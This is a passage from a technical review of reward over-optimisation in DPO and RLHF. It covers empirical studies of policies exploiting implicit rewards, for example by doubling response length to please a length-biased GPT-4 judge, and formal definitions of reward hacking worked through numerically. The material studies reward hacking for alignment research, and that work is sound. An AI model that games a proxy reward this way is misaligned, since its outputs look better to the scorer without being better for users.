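DPO kept about 92% of its best improvement over the starting model, and Dr. GRPO kept about 13%. Both best values are probably a little too high because each is the maximum of many noisy measurements. Dr. GRPO's final figure had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across three runs, which is small compared with its loss of almost 35 points.

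On these figures, reinforcement learning reached a slightly better policy than DPO and then made it much worse, while DPO stayed near its peak. Tang and colleagues found an advantage for online training, but they compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Ono and colleagues compared them at the end of training, so the two results may not conflict. The gold score of Dr. GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and fell beyond that. DPO may have declined less because it moved less, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how well each method uses a given KL budget.

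Showing DPO only at its best β tends to leave out the runs that deteriorate most. Rafailov and colleagues reported the whole range of β, and their 1-billion-parameter policies over-optimised almost immediately. Ono and colleagues also selected the KL penalty for Dr. GRPO by its gold win rate, so the selection doesn't by itself explain why reinforcement learning did so much worse.

Dr. GRPO's collapse is not typical of that method on this dataset either. With three other models, of 1.5, 2.8 and 3 billion parameters, its final win rates on Reddit summaries were between 63.6% and 89.9%, far above the starting models' 25.2% to 35.6%. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, the win rate fell in both cases tested, from 37.8% to 26.9% and from 47.9% to 42.3%. Ono and colleagues did not report DPO results for these models, so it is unknown whether the contrast between the two methods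 would hold for them.

### A report of no reward hacking

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) appears to conflict with these findings, reporting "no consistent evidence of reward hacking" after DPO. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, larger than any in the sweeps described above, and compared three policies. The first trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The second trained on pairs whose preferred response was the best of 16 newly generated responses to the prompt, as chosen by a reward model. The third continued from the second policy with another round of improved responses.

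The reward model scored the policy with two rounds of improvement higher than the one trained on the original data 58.6% of the time. To see whether this gain had weakened other abilities, the researchers ran four standard benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Training data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
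|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| One round of improvement | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Two rounds of improvement | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

The study describes these scores as largely stable, but all four are lower after two rounds than with the original data, and the score for following instructions fell by 7.6 points. One would expect a rising reward and falling benchmark scores from mild over-optimisation, but also if the policy had lost some skills that the new data did not exercise, so the figures don't establish hacking either.

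The test was not designed to detect whether quality rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. All the runs used β = 0.1, and the researchers did not plot quality against KL divergence. They also used the same reward model to select the training responses and to judge the results. If the policy had learnt to exploit that model's mistakes, the win rate would still have risen. Such exploitation would involve the explicit reward model used to select the data, rather than DPO's own implicit reward.

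### Limits of the measurements

All of these win rates come from models acting as judges. Ono and colleagues had other judges re-evaluate several policies trained by reinforcement learning, though none trained with DPO. The win rates changed a great deal, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. SignCert-PO, the method they propose, won 60.0% of comparisons according to the original judge, 78.5% according to GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% according to Gemma-3-27B. A curve from one judge may therefore show reasonably well which policy is better, but give little idea of how many people would prefer it.

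The two main experiments differ in whether the judge also labelled the training data. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the gold model did both, so any decline means that the policy had moved away from the preferences it was meant to learn. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human labels and evaluated with GPT-4, so their policies' scores could have fallen partly because the policies learned preferences of the human labellers that GPT-4's judgements don't reflect. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the design doesn't rule it out.

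The range of models and tasks is narrow. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to train larger models, and Tang and colleagues used policies with 770 million parameters in most experiments. The improvement from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters suggests that larger models might over-optimise less, but three sizes from one family are a weak basis for predicting how current models behave. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations, which don't include tasks such as long reasoning or programming, where answers are longer and often have a correct result.

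Gao and colleagues warned that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much training has optimised a policy, especially when comparing different methods. Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same loss online and offline, but the two procedures may still reach the same KL through different changes to the policy. KL also depends on response length, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token has a KL divergence of 5 nats over 50 tokens and 10 nats over 100. If training makes responses longer, the policy will appear to have moved further from the reference even if the divergence per token is unchanged.

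## Whether the policy exploits errors in its own implicit reward

A fall in win rate shows that training has harmed the policy, but not how. The harm counts as exploitation only if the policy has gained implicit reward through some feature that the true reward values much less or not at all. Since the average implicit reward rises with any move away from the reference, a convincing case needs a specific feature, with evidence that responses with more of it have become more likely and that the feature doesn't make them better. Length is the easiest feature to test because it can be measured by counting tokens.

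### Growth in length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's conversations. In both datasets, the preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for the summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for the conversation replies.

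Labellers had preferred responses that were 5 to 8% longer, and the trained policies extrapolated this preference, writing responses about twice as long as those in the data. Many were of lengths that rarely appeared in the data, and responses were longer at smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues had warned of this kind of extrapolation in explicit reward models.

This growth is direct evidence that the implicit reward favours length. If long responses are more common under the policy than under the reference, the average implicit reward of the long responses that the policy writes must be positive. It is harder to show that the extra length is worthless. GPT-4 was the judge in these experiments, and it tends to prefer longer answers, so padding could raise the measured win rate without helping any reader.

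### What a length penalty changes

Park and colleagues therefore tried removing the incentive. They subtracted α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the size of the penalty, and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual loss with one extra term:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(u + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)]

Here u is the gap in implicit reward, as before. When the longer response is preferred, the extra term accounts for part of the labellers' preference, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that pair. Suppose α is 0.05 and training has just begun, so u = 0. A pair of responses of equal length has a weight of 0.5 in the update. If the preferred response is 20 tokens longer, the weight falls to 0.27, and if it is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

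With the penalty, responses were only slightly longer than those of the fine-tuned starting model. Win rates rose a little on the conversations and fell a little on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Keeping the same win rate with much shorter answers is a good result when the judge favours length. Park and colleagues also compared policies with the same average response length, some trained with a penalty and a small β and others with no penalty and a β of 0.5. The penalised policies won by close to 20% on the conversations and 15% on the summaries even though they had moved further from the reference, so length is not just another measure of KL divergence.

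The clearest comparison is between two training runs on the conversations, both with β = 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO produced answers almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. In the penalised run, length hardly changed and the win rate improved steadily over two epochs. This run finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, responses almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which raises its win rate with the judge, and then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality.

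A second remedy gives similar results. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and changes how the loss computes likelihoods to reduce that sensitivity. Responses became 10 to 40% shorter and performance improved. If this diagnosis is right, some of the growth in response length comes from the form of the loss rather than from labellers' preference for longer answers.

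However, removing the incentive for length does not remove over-optimisation. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model and varied the KL budget. The curve of win rate against KL divergence changed shape but still declined at large budgets, and they thought the penalty might have made the decline worse. At small budgets, the penalised policies had lower win rates than ordinary DPO, although they did better once the comparison allowed for length. The steady improvement that Park and colleagues saw may be partly due to their penalised policy staying close to the reference model, which could have kept it from reaching the decline.

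### Regressions of implicit reward on length

Park and colleagues also looked for a bias towards length in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no relation to length on responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on responses the policy had written. They concluded that the learned reward is biased towards length outside the training data, and that the policy exploits this bias.

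Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression for several model sizes and KL budgets, using the models' own responses to held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesise that a policy whose capacity is limited, by either few parameters or a small KL budget, relies on the simplest features that predict the labels.

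These regressions are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the correlation would arise without any bias towards length. Like the KL divergence, the implicit reward of the policy's own responses tends to grow with every token. Suppose a policy ends its responses exactly as often as the reference policy does, so their lengths are unchanged, but its choice of words differs by 0.02 nats per token. At β = 1, its 50-token responses will have an average implicit reward of 1, and its 100-token responses 2. If lengths vary as much as they do in Anthropic's conversations and each token contributes independently, length will explain about 40% of the variation in implicit reward. That is within the range Park and colleagues reported, although this policy is not biased towards longer responses.

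For responses written by the reference policy, the average contribution per token is negative, so the same policy would show the opposite, negative correlation with length. We should therefore expect the dataset and the policy's own responses to differ in any case. The dataset may even show no correlation because a real bias towards length cancels the negative one.

This arithmetic predicts that length should explain more of the variation as the policy moves further from the reference, but Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse. Something else must also contribute at small budgets, and reliance on simple features is a reasonable candidate. However, the same result makes length a poor explanation for the decline in quality, which is worst at large budgets. Across model sizes, reliance on length and over-optimisation are related, since the 1-billion-parameter model relied on length the most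 and over-optimised the soonest.

### Accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of responses

Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the accuracy with which a policy's implicit reward ranked preference pairs was unrelated to the quality of its responses, although one might expect a link if that reward is a proxy. Even across sizes, DPO and SLiC showed little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs more accurately and wrote better responses. The loss did not predict win rate either, although in ordinary pre-training and instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with better performance.

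This seems to count against the view that the implicit reward is a proxy like any other. Gao and colleagues found that explicit reward models trained on more data were safer to optimise, so the quality of the fit mattered for those models. If a better fit brings no benefit in DPO, something other than errors in the fitted reward may determine the policy's quality.

We should expect a weak correlation if the proxy view is right, at least among runs that differ in β, as those at each model size did. In the earlier example where labellers overrated response C, the fitted reward was equally accurate at every β, and the policy deteriorated at small β only because it followed that reward more closely. Similarly, in RLHF, when developers optimise against a single reward model, its accuracy stays fixed while the gold score rises and falls.

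Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of errors. A reward that scores a bad response 10 above a good one has the same accuracy as a reward that scores it 0.1 above, but does far more damage to the policy. And as Huang and colleagues' example showed, a reward can be accurate on pairs from the dataset but badly wrong about the policy's own responses.

The reply is weaker for checkpoints from a single run. In RLHF, developers can improve the proxy without changing the policy, but every DPO update changes both. A later checkpoint may fit the preference pairs better but write worse responses, and we can't tell from its accuracy whether the new fit or the greater distance from the reference model made them worse.

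### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

A direct comparison of implicit and explicit reward models avoids some of these difficulties. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from the same three chat models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 2 billion. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then measured its accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

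On the familiar data, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, so neither kind was clearly better. On the unfamiliar data, the explicit model won more than 90%. Across the out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The explicit model also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they kept the prompts but took the responses from a different language model. The change of responses is more relevant to exploitation, because a policy's responses also change during training.

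The difference affected the policies too. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then continued training for two rounds on new responses labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward. After the first DPO training, its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, was 10.1%. Labels from the explicit reward raised this to 13.9%, while labels from the model's own implicit reward raised it to 11.1%.

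Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a reason for the difference in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained four small models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four agreeing and four disagreeing responses they had written. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked these responses perfectly, even with new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

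The cause is how an update on one response affects others. An explicit reward model scores a vector representing the whole response, so raising the score of "I agree" also raises the scores of responses with similar vectors, even if their words differ. An implicit reward is calculated from token probabilities, and raising the probability of one word lowers that of the alternatives, which are often its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one, which would produce a score below 50%.

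Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, the implicit reward never learns to distinguish two tokens that were absent from the training data, however long training lasts. The proof assumes that training leaves the model's internal vectors unchanged. Under the same assumption, an explicit reward can learn to distinguish such tokens if the vectors reflect meaning. Training did change the vectors in the experiments, so the theorem describes the mechanism but does not predict the results exactly.

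They also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same content, different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
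| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better in the third row, so implicit rewards do not always generalise worse. Lin and colleagues based their finding on shifts between chat, instruction and summarisation datasets, and didn't test code or reasoning. On familiar chat data, only the second study found a clear advantage for explicit rewards. Razin and colleagues say that factors other than wording probably matter, but they don't explain the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects.

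### Whether judging is easier to learn than generating

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO are equivalent even with a restricted policy class, provided the reward model can express exactly the rewards that policies in the class can express implicitly. The result holds for any number of preference pairs and any coverage, but it requires exact optimisation. The version with a reference policy also requires that the model can represent the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues' example falls outside the theorem because its reward model can score each response separately but its policy can't.

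Swamy and colleagues then approximated these conditions as closely as they could, using Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learnt from the same pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Offline training used DPO with the same settings on the original pairs. Online training still did better, by about 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

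The explicit rewards were more accurate even on held-out pairs from the training distribution. To see which part of the implicit reward was responsible, Swamy and colleagues trained a version without the reference policy, which uses only the log-probability of the response. It was less accurate than the explicit reward but more accurate than the full DPO reward. The three ranked in the same order when used to choose the best of many new summaries. Scoring a response token by token therefore made the reward worse even without the reference policy. Razin and colleagues likewise found that removing the reference policy did not make the implicit reward as accurate as the explicit one.

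Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model has to learn only the simpler task, and reinforcement learning then searches among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO has to learn a preference at every token, accounting for everything that might follow, which should require more data. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one as large as the policy.

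They also tested cases where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. On two-word summaries, online training improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. When the true reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training brought no improvement. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is conclusive. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them, which would also shrink the gap between online and offline training. In the overlap test, the reward model had no access to the human-written summaries for new posts, so its feedback may have been poor.

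Razin and colleagues dispute the explanation as it applies to accuracy. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without making correct answers more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. At δ = β = 1, a correct answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion attempts might become 2.7 times as likely, but would still almost never appear. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward, yet the model produced no correct routes.

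So an implicit reward can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. But the proof doesn't establish how many examples this takes, and the argument of Swamy and colleagues is about the amount of data needed. The routes were all orderings of the same points, so the task didn't involve the changes of wording that implicit rewards handle poorly. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may still explain why DPO policies do worse than RLHF policies, which is a separate question from why their rewards are less accurate.

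*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective, which supports the view that generating is harder. Its remedy is also consistent with the other explanation. Removing the softmax made the implicit reward more effective, and the softmax makes words compete with their synonyms because it turns token scores into probabilities that sum to one.

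### Features other than length

The main evidence that policies exploit length is the doubling of response length and the effects of the penalty. The evidence that they exploit other features is much less direct. Rafailov and colleagues take the decline that remains under the penalty as a sign that policies exploit more than length. This decline does show that length isn't the only cause of the harm, but over-fitting or a loss of control over unseen responses could also produce it, without the reward overrating any particular feature. The penalty can't help find such a feature because someone has to specify in advance what to penalise, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

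The most plausible error for a policy to exploit is the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. A reward tied to particular tokens could lead a policy to repeat phrases typical of preferred responses, whether or not they improved an answer. The paraphrase experiment shows that implicit rewards can have this flaw. However, Razin and colleagues measured how the rewards ranked existing responses, not whether policies learned to write the overrated ones.

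One result from Swamy and colleagues is some evidence against this kind of exploitation. They sampled summaries from a DPO policy, kept the one that a DPO reward scored highest, and found that this raised the win rate. If the highest-scoring summaries had mostly exploited errors in the reward, selecting them should have lowered the win rate. But they had tuned their DPO policies carefully, so these had probably not been optimised far past the point of best performance. The same selection might fail on a policy trained with a very small β, because errors in its reward would have more influence on what it writes.

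## Formal definitions and what each says about direct alignment

Whether a deteriorating DPO policy is hacking its reward depends partly on how reward hacking is defined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, gives the usual account, in which optimisation drives the policy towards responses that score highly under the learned reward but lack a correspondingly high true reward. This account assumes developers first learn a reward and then optimise a policy against it. It also doesn't specify how far the true reward has to fall short. Formal definitions resolve these two points differently, so the same DPO policy can count as reward hacking under one definition but not under another.

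### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is a good answer with a true reward of 1, while B and C are worthless and have a true reward of 0. The preference data compare only A with B, and labellers prefer A. The table shows a possible DPO run at β = 1, with one checkpoint midway.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
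|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Final | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.15 |

The loss falls at every stage, and by the end the implicit reward correctly ranks A above B, by 2.28. But the policy now produces C 78% of the time, and its average true reward is well below the reference policy's.

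Rashidinejad and Tian object to examples of this kind, in which a policy changes the probability of a response that isn't in the data, because gradient-based training wouldn't update the parameters for such a response. In a language model, however, C can gain probability through shared weights, as "Yes" did in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The example illustrates how the definitions work but doesn't show how often training ends this way.

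### Opposite rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. Write J_r(π) for the average reward r of the responses that a policy π gives. A proxy reward r̂ and the true reward r are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_r̂(π) < J_r̂(π′) and J_r(π) > J_r(π′)

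Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

One of their illustrations is a household robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. Its proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. As long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

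If the robot can act at random, even the safer proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Language models also sample their responses, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the set of policies includes every small variation on at least one policy, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or they rank all the policies in the set identically. This is because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and unless two non-constant linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

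For a single prompt, the implicit and true rewards rank all policies identically only if the implicit reward equals the true reward times a positive number, plus a constant. Training on a finite dataset will almost never achieve this exactly, so even a good DPO policy has a hackable implicit reward if the set includes all possible policies. The midpoint policy in the example has an implicit reward of 0.47 for A, −0.92 for B and −0.69 for C. This implicit reward ranks a policy that always gives C above one that gives B 99% of the time and A 1% of the time, but the true reward ranks the second policy slightly higher. The midpoint's implicit reward is therefore hackable, even though training up to that point has raised the true reward from 0.50 to 0.80.

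Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts all policies equally, including those that training is very unlikely to reach. The theorem doesn't automatically cover real networks, because a network with far fewer weights than possible responses can't make every small variation on its policy. Their account of such restricted policy sets is incomplete.

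The definition is more informative if the set contains only policies that training produced. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The definition therefore leaves open whether a particular training run involved a reversal, at least when the proxy is an explicit reward model.

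### Why the trained policy always scores higher than the reference

With an implicit reward, half of the answer is known in advance, because the trained policy's average reward is never lower than the reference policy's. By the identities already given, the average is β KL(π‖π_ref) over the trained policy's responses and −β KL(π_ref‖π) over the reference policy's. Subtracting the second from the first, which is this report's own step, gives β times the sum of the two divergences. This is positive unless the policies are identical. In the example, the average implicit reward is 3.15 for the final policy and −1.98 for the reference policy.

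For this pair of policies, the proxy part of Skalse and colleagues' condition always holds, so the pair meets the full condition if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The implicit reward also changes whenever the policy does. This makes it hard to compare two checkpoints, because their implicit rewards can rank the same policies differently, as they do in the example.

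| Policy | Average true reward | Average under the midpoint's implicit reward | Average under the final implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | −0.22 | −1.98 |
| Midpoint | 0.80 | 0.19 | −1.33 |
| Final | 0.20 | −0.47 | 3.15 |

The midpoint's implicit reward ranks the three policies in the same order as the true reward, so it is unhackable relative to these policies. The final implicit reward ranks the worst policy first. Between the midpoint and the end, the true reward falls from 0.80 to 0.20, but whether the proxy rises or falls depends on which of the two implicit rewards serves as the proxy. The identities don't resolve this, because they compare a policy only with the reference.

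At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero for every response. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward, so the proxy becomes hackable only as the policy changes.

Under the ideal conditions in which DPO and RLHF reach the same policy, runs with different values of β all end with the same implicit reward up to a constant, so that reward can serve as a fixed proxy for comparing them. Checkpoints within a run can't be compared this way because they have not reached the minimum of the loss.

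### A correlated proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition needs two things that the informal account lacks. It must exclude scores that were never reasonable proxies, since optimising the negative of the true reward would do harm but would be odd to call hacking. It must also set a threshold for how badly a policy has to perform, because a mediocre policy isn't necessarily a result of hacking.

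They use the reference policy, which they call the base policy, for both purposes. A score r̂ is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, over responses that the reference policy gives, is positive:

ρ = E_ref[(r̂ − J_r̂(π_ref))(r − J_r(π_ref))] / (σ_r̂ σ_r) > 0

where σ_r̂ and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy:

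J_r(π) < J_r(π_ref)

The proxy is hackable if this happens to a policy that maximises it without any penalty. (Their general version concerns agents that act over many steps and counts how often an agent reaches each state. With one prompt and one complete response, this reduces to the policy's own probabilities.)

In traffic control, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. An optimised fleet of automated cars raised average speed by blocking the ramps onto a motorway, which kept traffic moving on the main road but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The correlation did not hold for this behaviour, which human drivers hardly ever show.

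The three-response example fits this pattern. The correlation between the final implicit reward and the true reward is 0.82 under the reference policy, even though the implicit reward ranks the worthless response C highest. C hardly affects the correlation because the reference policy produces it only 1% of the time. The trained policy's true reward of 0.20 is below the reference policy's 0.50, so this is reward hacking. The proxy is also hackable, because the policy that maximises it always produces C and so gets zero true reward.

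The midpoint's implicit reward is hackable under the definition based on opposite rankings, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues'. Its correlation with the true reward is above 0.99, and the policy that maximises it always gives A, the best response. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It uses the threshold to show that a proxy is not hackable, by proving that the proxy's optimal policy does at least as well as the reference.

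Part of this definition also holds automatically for DPO, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. The two conditions left to check are that the policy's true reward has fallen below the reference policy's and that the correlation is positive.

The correlation condition can determine whether a fall in true reward counts as hacking. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the responses P, Q and R have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and nearly all comparisons are between P and R. DPO lowers the average true reward from 1.00 to 0.85. The resulting implicit reward ranks Q, the best response, last, and its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is −0.5. It is therefore not a correlated proxy, and the fall doesn't count as hacking. Yet the implicit reward has exactly the right gap between P and R, which make up almost all the data. The classification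 depends on measuring the correlation over the reference policy's responses, which may differ from those in the dataset.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true reward of any policy whose responses the reference policy could give:

(J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref))/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ)[(J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(π_ref))/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference. The formula subtracts a penalty from the gain in proxy reward. This penalty increases with distance from the reference and shrinks as the correlation improves.

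At the midpoint of the example, χ² is 0.36, and the formula guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.79, just below the actual 0.80. At the end, χ² is 59.9, and the guarantee is only 0.19, just below the actual 0.20. A developer could thus use the theorem to tell a safe rise in implicit reward from an unsafe one, which they couldn't do from the rise alone. But they would need to know ρ, which depends on the unobserved true reward.

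Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments to check that it matches cases people already regard as hacking. In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced the average true reward from 16.37 for the reference policy to 9.16. They trained these policies by reinforcement learning and did not test whether the definition suits DPO.

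### A peak and a fall

Rafailov and colleagues use a working definition that needs no proxy, under which a method over-optimises if the quality of its policies rises and then falls as the KL budget grows.

The example shows over-optimisation because the true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then falls to 0.20 as the KL divergence increases from 0 to 0.19 and then to 3.15 nats. A single policy is not enough to establish this, because the definition concerns a curve. Comparing only the reference and final policies would show that training had done harm, but not whether stopping earlier would have helped.

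This definition avoids the problem of the changing implicit reward, since the KL divergence and the gold reward have the same meaning at every checkpoint. However, it doesn't identify a cause. If an excessive learning rate gradually damaged a model's grammar after some early progress, quality would rise and then fall as the model moved away from the reference, even if the implicit reward had no error that the policy could exploit.

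The definition also excludes harm that begins immediately. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the true reward falls from the first update, so it never peaks after the start. The definition could count the starting policy as the peak, but then it would no longer require training to improve the policy first.

### Errors due to chance

Rashidinejad and Tian define reward hacking as harm caused by chance errors in the labels of responses that the dataset covers poorly. They distinguish two types. In Type I, a poor response looks better than it is, and the trained policy has a low true reward as a result. In Type II, a good response looks worse than it is, and training makes the initial policy worse.

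Two propositions make these verbal definitions more precise. Both concern a single prompt with three responses, whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ), where each response has its own θ between 0 and 1, so every probability stays between about 0.16 and 0.58.

The Type I result uses constructed cases in which the best response has more than half the probability in the data-generating distribution. With a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, DPO still produces a policy whose average true reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. This gap is over a third of the largest that such restricted policies allow. In the Type II cases, the initial policy is already the best available, and with the same probability DPO lowers its average true reward by more than 0.1. Both results hold for every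 positive β.

The 10% bound is the product of two probabilities. A rare response that appears in the data once on average has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. If its true reward is 1 below that of the response it is compared with, the labeller still has a 27% chance of preferring it, as Rashidinejad and Tian note.

Neither type fits the three-response example. C doesn't appear in the data, so no unlucky label can have made it look good, and the label for A over B is correct. If the data also included a single comparison between A and C, the labeller happened to choose C, and training made C common, that would be Type I hacking. Type II hacking could occur if the data came from another model that rarely produced A, and the labeller chose B in the only comparison between A and B. Training could then make A less likely, although the reference policy already produced it half the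 time.

In their introduction, Rashidinejad and Tian describe reward hacking more loosely, as a system being drawn to choices that look good only under the learned reward. C would fit that description. The narrower types leave out any error that isn't due to chance, including the best-documented case of exploitation in DPO. The policies Park and colleagues trained doubled the length of their responses by extrapolating a small but real preference in the data. Labels from more people with the same preference wouldn't have removed this error.

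By giving the cause, however, this definition indicates what would help, which is more labels for the rare response.

### Coverage and the amount of data

Huang and colleagues ask a different question: how much data does a training method need to avoid over-optimisation? Their answer depends on how well the data cover a policy, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

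The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and rises as a policy favours responses that the reference seldom gives. It equals 1 + χ² in Laidlaw and colleagues' notation and 1 + 2χ² in Huang and colleagues', because the latter include a factor of ½ in their definition of χ². If a policy always gives the same response, its coefficient is 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy gives that response.

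| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| Always gives A | 2 | 1 |
| Final | 61 | 0.20 |
| Always gives C | 100 | 0 |

The coefficient C(π) limits how badly a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses can misjudge those of another policy π. When the model estimates the reward gap between a response from π and one from the reference policy, the average size of its error is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error for two responses from the reference policy. In the example, the final implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of 1.3 under the reference policy, so the limit for the final policy is about 7.8 × 1.3, or 10.4. The actual average error is 5.5.

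A training method is robust, in Huang and colleagues' sense, if it can compete with any well-covered policy without needing data on badly covered ones. Choose a comparator policy π* and a tolerance ε. With high probability, the method should produce a policy whose average true reward is no more than ε below that of π*, using a number of comparisons roughly proportional to

C(π*)/ε²

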